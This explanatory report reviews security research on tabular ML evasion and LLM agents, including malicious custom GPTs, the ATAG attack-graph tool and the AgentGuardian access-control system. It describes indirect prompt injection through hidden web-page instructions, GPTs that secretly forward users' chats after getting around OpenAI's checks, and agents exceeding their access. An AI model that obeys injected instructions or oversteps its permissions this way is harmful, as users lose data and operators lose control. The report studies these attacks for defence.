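| HopSkipJump | 100% | About 120,000 | About half or fewer |
| Substitute model, important features | 20–86% | 1 | 20% or fewer |
| Substitute model, random features | 3–14% | 1 | 14–29% |

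The attacks with a substitute model were also hard to detect on the other data. On the video records they succeeded about half the time, and the detectors caught almost none of them. This is worrying for defenders, but the test gave the attackers a considerable advantage because they had as much training data as the model's owner, from the same source and with the same features. A real attacker would often have less data and would probably succeed less often.

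The experiment also casts some doubt on the severity score. Bitton and colleagues gave 7.9 to evasion attacks that use only a model's decisions, with HopSkipJump as their example, partly because such attacks require little from the attacker. But 120,000 queries for one altered record could be expensive, and a company could easily notice them. The score distinguishes between limited and full query access but doesn't count queries, so an attack that needs 300 gets much the same score as one that needs 120,000.

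Itzhakev and colleagues published the study in *Applied Soft Computing* in January 2026. Researchers elsewhere also work on tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, cites the 2022 attack by Mathov and others. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers poisoning and evasion of large, general-purpose models for tables and cites N-BaIoT.

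No outside group seems to have published a test of the severity score. Shabtai's group has since developed another risk assessment method, *FRAME* (2025), for system owners who know their own systems but not adversarial machine learning. The team tried it on six real applications, including an e-mail security system, and reported that its results closely matched experts' analysis. This evidence is broader than a test on one simplified network, but it still relies on expert opinion. A stronger test would compare the predicted risks with attacks on systems in use.

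## Security of language models and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An attacker can often attack an LLM with ordinary sentences, whereas the attacks on tabular models alter numbers. The LLM receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to that text to make the LLM act against the intent of its user or operator.

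The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the prompt, and indirect if the attacker hides them in something the LLM will read, such as a web page. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report in which someone has hidden a request for confidential files. A simple chatbot might write a strange summary, but an AI agent with access to the user's files and e-mail could find the files and send them to the attacker.

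### Malicious versions of ChatGPT

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. A builder could write instructions for a GPT, give it documents and connect it to outside services. Two months later, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024) warned that builders could use these features against a GPT's users. Shabtai and Elovici were the last two of its six authors. A malicious GPT is more like a malicious phone app than a prompt injection attack, because its builder is allowed to write its instructions.

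The team described three threats: steering users towards insecure software, inserting harmful code into answers, and stealing information. They built GPTs to demonstrate each one. Most posed as programming assistants. Another, called Psychology, invited people to discuss their feelings and forwarded their messages to an outside server, although OpenAI had told users that builders would not see their chats. ChatGPT asked for permission before contacting the server, but the team expected few people to check what the request contained. They did not test this on users.

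OpenAI's own checks caught some of the GPTs, but the team got around many of the checks. The team then had ChatGPT inspect the GPTs. It recognised every attack from transcripts except the thefts of information. When it was given each GPT's instructions, documents and connections instead, it found the attack every time, probably because the settings can reveal a theft that the conversation doesn't. However, the team describes tests only on its own malicious GPTs, so the false positive rate is unknown, and an inspector that called every GPT dangerous would have scored just as well.

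Antebi and colleagues advised OpenAI to inspect every GPT before publication, as Google does with Android apps, and to let users rate them. In the same month, another group published *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024), a broader analysis of threats to GPTs. More than 30,000 GPTs were already public by then.

Security problems continued as the number of GPTs grew to three million. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, extracted the hidden instructions of popular GPTs with a success rate above 80%. In these attacks users target the GPT's builder, so the figure doesn't measure how common malicious GPTs were. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) is more relevant to the Psychology example. OpenAI had a review process by then, but still warned users that it did not verify the privacy practices of the outside services that GPTs contacted.

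OpenAI is retiring GPTs and says people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish them. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for the affected company accounts, and its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* extends the change to all ChatGPT plans. OpenAI is replacing GPTs with plugins, which also combine a creator's instructions with connected apps. The 2024 demonstrations are therefore mostly of historical interest, but a dishonest plugin creator might try similar tricks.

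### ATAG: attack graphs for AI agents

In applications where several AI agents pass work to each other, one misled agent can mislead the next. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), with Shabtai as last author, extends MulVAL to trace how this spreads from agent to agent.

An analyst first describes the application as logical facts: which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which tools they have and which of them can reach the internet. ATAG then looks up each agent's LLM in a database of known vulnerabilities and adds the matches as further facts. Finally, MulVAL draws the attack graph, using new rules the team wrote for attacks on agents.

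The team created the database because no standard catalogue listed vulnerabilities by LLM version. Each record describes an attack, the version it works on, the tools involved, the kind of harm and, where known, the success rate. For example, one attack that plants a malicious file among an LLM's reference documents succeeded 64% of the time on a small version of Llama 3.

One of the two test applications plans holidays. When a traveller asks for a trip, for example to Palermo, three agents work in turn. The first extracts the destination, dates and interests, the second researches the city online, and the third writes the itinerary. In the team's scenario, an attacker adds a recommendation for a website to the traveller's request. The research agent visits the site, which contains hidden instructions, and the itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

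ATAG represents this as three steps:

| Agent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City selection | Receives the user's request; its LLM has a known vulnerability to malicious links; it has no input filter | Prompt injection |
| Travel research | Receives data from the first agent; its LLM has a known vulnerability to malicious outside contacts; it can reach the internet | "Excessive agency": it goes beyond its intended job |
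| Itinerary | Receives data from the second agent; its LLM has a known vulnerability to planted content; it writes the final answer | Misinformation |

A defender could break this path by adding an input filter to the first agent, for instance.

But the real application might still be unsafe, because these rules treat the research agent as at risk only if the first agent is. If the research agent found a malicious page in an ordinary search, the traveller could get the same bad itinerary, but the graph would show no path to it. ATAG also models a filter as either present or absent, although real filters stop some attacks and miss others. The team notes that users can add more rules.

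ATAG can also rank dangers using a risk score for each agent. The score multiplies the agent's number of links to other agents, a rough measure of potential harm, by the success rate of attacks on its LLM. An agent with three links and a 64% attack success rate would score 1.92. The number of links seems a poor guide to harm in some cases, since an agent that can empty a bank account may have only one link.

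The other test application answers e-mail, and its graph ends in the leak of private messages. Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. This shows the method is feasible, but the team wrote the rules with these two attacks in mind. To measure predictive accuracy, they would need to run ATAG on applications they had not studied and check whether independent attackers found the same paths or ones it missed.

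The database is another weak point. At publication it had 44 records on 37 LLM versions, from three papers and the team's own experiments. With little more than one record per version, the lack of a record is almost no evidence that an LLM is safe. Companies also replace their models quickly. All the agents in both tests used GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small, cheap model in 2025. The team plans to expand the database, test ATAG on larger applications and develop automatic ways to block the paths it finds.

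### AgentGuardian: learning what an agent may do

ATAG helps a designer find weaknesses before an attack, while *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop an agent during one. Like N-BaIoT, it learns from harmless behaviour, but it produces readable rules instead of a neural network. These rules, called access-control policies, specify which tools an agent may use, with which inputs and in what order. Elovici and Shabtai are again the last two authors.

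During a trial period, people use the agent normally while AgentGuardian records its tool calls. AgentGuardian turns each call into a list of 150 numbers. Most represent the meaning of text, such as the input to the tool and the LLM's written reasoning, and six are measurements such as the time of day. Similar calls have similar numbers, so the program can group them.

For each group, AgentGuardian works out the normal range of every measurement and a text pattern that covers the inputs. It builds the patterns from shared beginnings and endings, and an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the overlapping ones. Separately, it draws a graph of which tools followed which. Once the agent is in use, a call must pass this test:

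allowed = (sequence is in the graph) and (call fits group 1, or group 2, or any other group)

A call fits a group only if it matches both the group's text pattern and its ranges. If a call fails this check, AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the LLM to stop. It can also shut the agent down in serious cases.

The paper's main example is a policy for an agent that reads files for research. The policy allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the hours observed in the trial period, and limits the length of the text and the processing time. The agent must list the files in a folder before it reads one, and may then read another or search the internet. If a hidden instruction caused the agent to try to e-mail a file immediately after reading it, AgentGuardian would block the attempt because that sequence is not in the graph.

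According to Abaev and colleagues, the policy also restricts the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI, and to certain file names within AI. The printed pattern does not do this:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars mean "or", and `[^\s]*` matches any characters except spaces. The third option therefore accepts every text file whose path has no spaces, including one called `./Salaries/2026.txt`, and makes the first two options pointless. The pattern could be a misprint, but if AgentGuardian produced it, the policy was much looser than its developers thought. A person can at least find such a mistake by reading the rule, whereas finding one in a neural network would be much harder.

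More generally, text patterns work poorly for inputs that are related in meaning but not in spelling. The team gives the example of a travel agent whose users ask about New York, Washington and Chicago. AgentGuardian could group these as American cities, but the names have no common spelling, so a pattern would have to either list them and reject Boston, or accept almost any words.

### How well AgentGuardian worked

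The team tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches a topic and e-mails a summary and another that diagnoses computer faults. For each, they wrote 100 harmless requests, 60 for learning and 40 for the test, and 10 misleading ones. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Application | Misleading cases missed | Harmless cases wrongly rejected | Harmless runs that failed because of LLM errors |
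|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Total | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

In the six failed runs, the LLM made a mistake without any attack, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged all six. The team reasonably does not count these as wrong rejections, since the runs had already gone wrong. Still, 14 of 80 harmless requests (17.5%) did not go through normally for the user.

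Four of the eight wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four involved sequences of steps that had not come up in the trial period. These errors occurred even though the team let most measurements go up to twice their normal limit before counting a violation.

AgentGuardian missed 2 of 20 misleading cases, but 20 cases are too few to establish how many attacks it would miss. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 32%. For the research assistant, where it missed none, the interval would still extend to 31%.

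The authors wrote the scenarios themselves, so they were not a random sample. Some also look easy. One printed example for the research assistant has an e-mail address with two @ signs and another has an address with none, and an ordinary web form would reject both. The IT support examples are more realistic, with system commands added to complaints about slow computers. None of the five printed examples hides instructions in a file or web page, although the authors describe this as a main threat.

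Abaev and colleagues chose their own scenarios rather than a standard collection of attacks on agents, such as AgentDojo or Agent Security Bench, because they wanted to test both the inputs and the order of steps. That is a fair reason to add scenarios, but without a shared test it is hard to tell whether AgentGuardian works better than similar systems.

The paper acknowledges that no trial period can cover every valid request and that looser rules let more attacks through. The patterns accepted practically any text with only 10 examples and became much stricter with 60. Where a tool takes free text, a pattern can't reliably separate a harmless instruction from a malicious one. When the team switched to the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the number of failed harmless runs rose from 6 to 37, and they found that such errors in the recordings lead to worse policies.

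AgentGuardian also shares a weakness with Kitsune and N-BaIoT because it assumes that nobody attacks during the trial period. The team suggests leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Either step would help against a single odd request, but perhaps not against an attacker who patiently repeated it.

### Other ways to control agents

Researchers have proposed many other controls. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent ones, including these four:

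| System | How it restricts an agent |
|---|---|
| Progent | Checks each tool call and its inputs against a policy, and requires approval to widen the policy |
| DRIFT | Works out the expected steps and inputs from the user's task, and can revise them along the way |
| CaMeL | Keeps planning separate from untrusted data, and tracks where each value came from |
| Fides | Labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and tracks the labels as the agent works |

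Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that policies like Progent's can bring the success rate of attacks close to zero, but object that people have to write them by hand. According to their own comparison table, however, an LLM can generate Progent's policies, so AgentGuardian's advantage is smaller than this objection suggests. Learning policies from real use could still save work when an agent does the same few tasks every day.

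AgentGuardian checks whether an action looks normal, while CaMeL and Fides check whether a piece of data may influence the action or leave the system. Suppose an agent often e-mails summaries to colleagues, and a hidden instruction makes it send a confidential one to the wrong colleague. Every step looks normal, so AgentGuardian would probably allow it. A system that tracks the data could block it if someone had written a suitable rule.

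Zhou and Zhang make two points about agents in general that also apply to learned policies. First, an agent may choose a plan that needs more access than the task does. If it does so throughout the trial period, AgentGuardian will learn the excessive access as normal. Second, a permission can be used up. An agent allowed to buy one item might ask two other agents to buy it, and each purchase would look acceptable by itself. A rule about normal inputs and sequences would miss the extra purchase because it does not track the limit the agents share.

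AgentGuardian limits repeated steps and processing time, which might give it an advantage against attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop, although its printed examples include no such attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences. All of them protect an agent from manipulation and 17 also protect confidential data, but the survey counts none that protect against attacks that make an agent unusable. There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation of AgentGuardian yet.

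### Public statements

Shabtai has stated most of his public views in papers with several authors. In *AgentGuardian*, the team argues that filtering an LLM's inputs and outputs is not enough, because two actions that look harmless can do damage together. For example, an agent might save private data to a temporary file and then e-mail the file. The team wants controls on the tools themselves. The advice to OpenAI in the 2024 paper is also a joint position.

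Shabtai's profile on Ben-Gurion University's research portal is a short list of interests, including machine learning, cyber security, fraud detection and recommender systems. It doesn't include LLMs or agents, so it may be several years old.

The portal also lists two media notices about joint research papers. A NewsRx notice covers D-Score, a method that uses experts' judgements to assess how easily defenders can detect attacks on IoT devices (Ben-Gurion University, 2023). A Computer News Today notice covers work on adversarial learning in the physical world by Shabtai with Ben Nassi, Elovici and Jacob Shams (Ben-Gurion University, 2026). Neither entry quotes Shabtai, and the profile and entries contain no statement by Shabtai on catastrophic AI risk, alignment or regulation.
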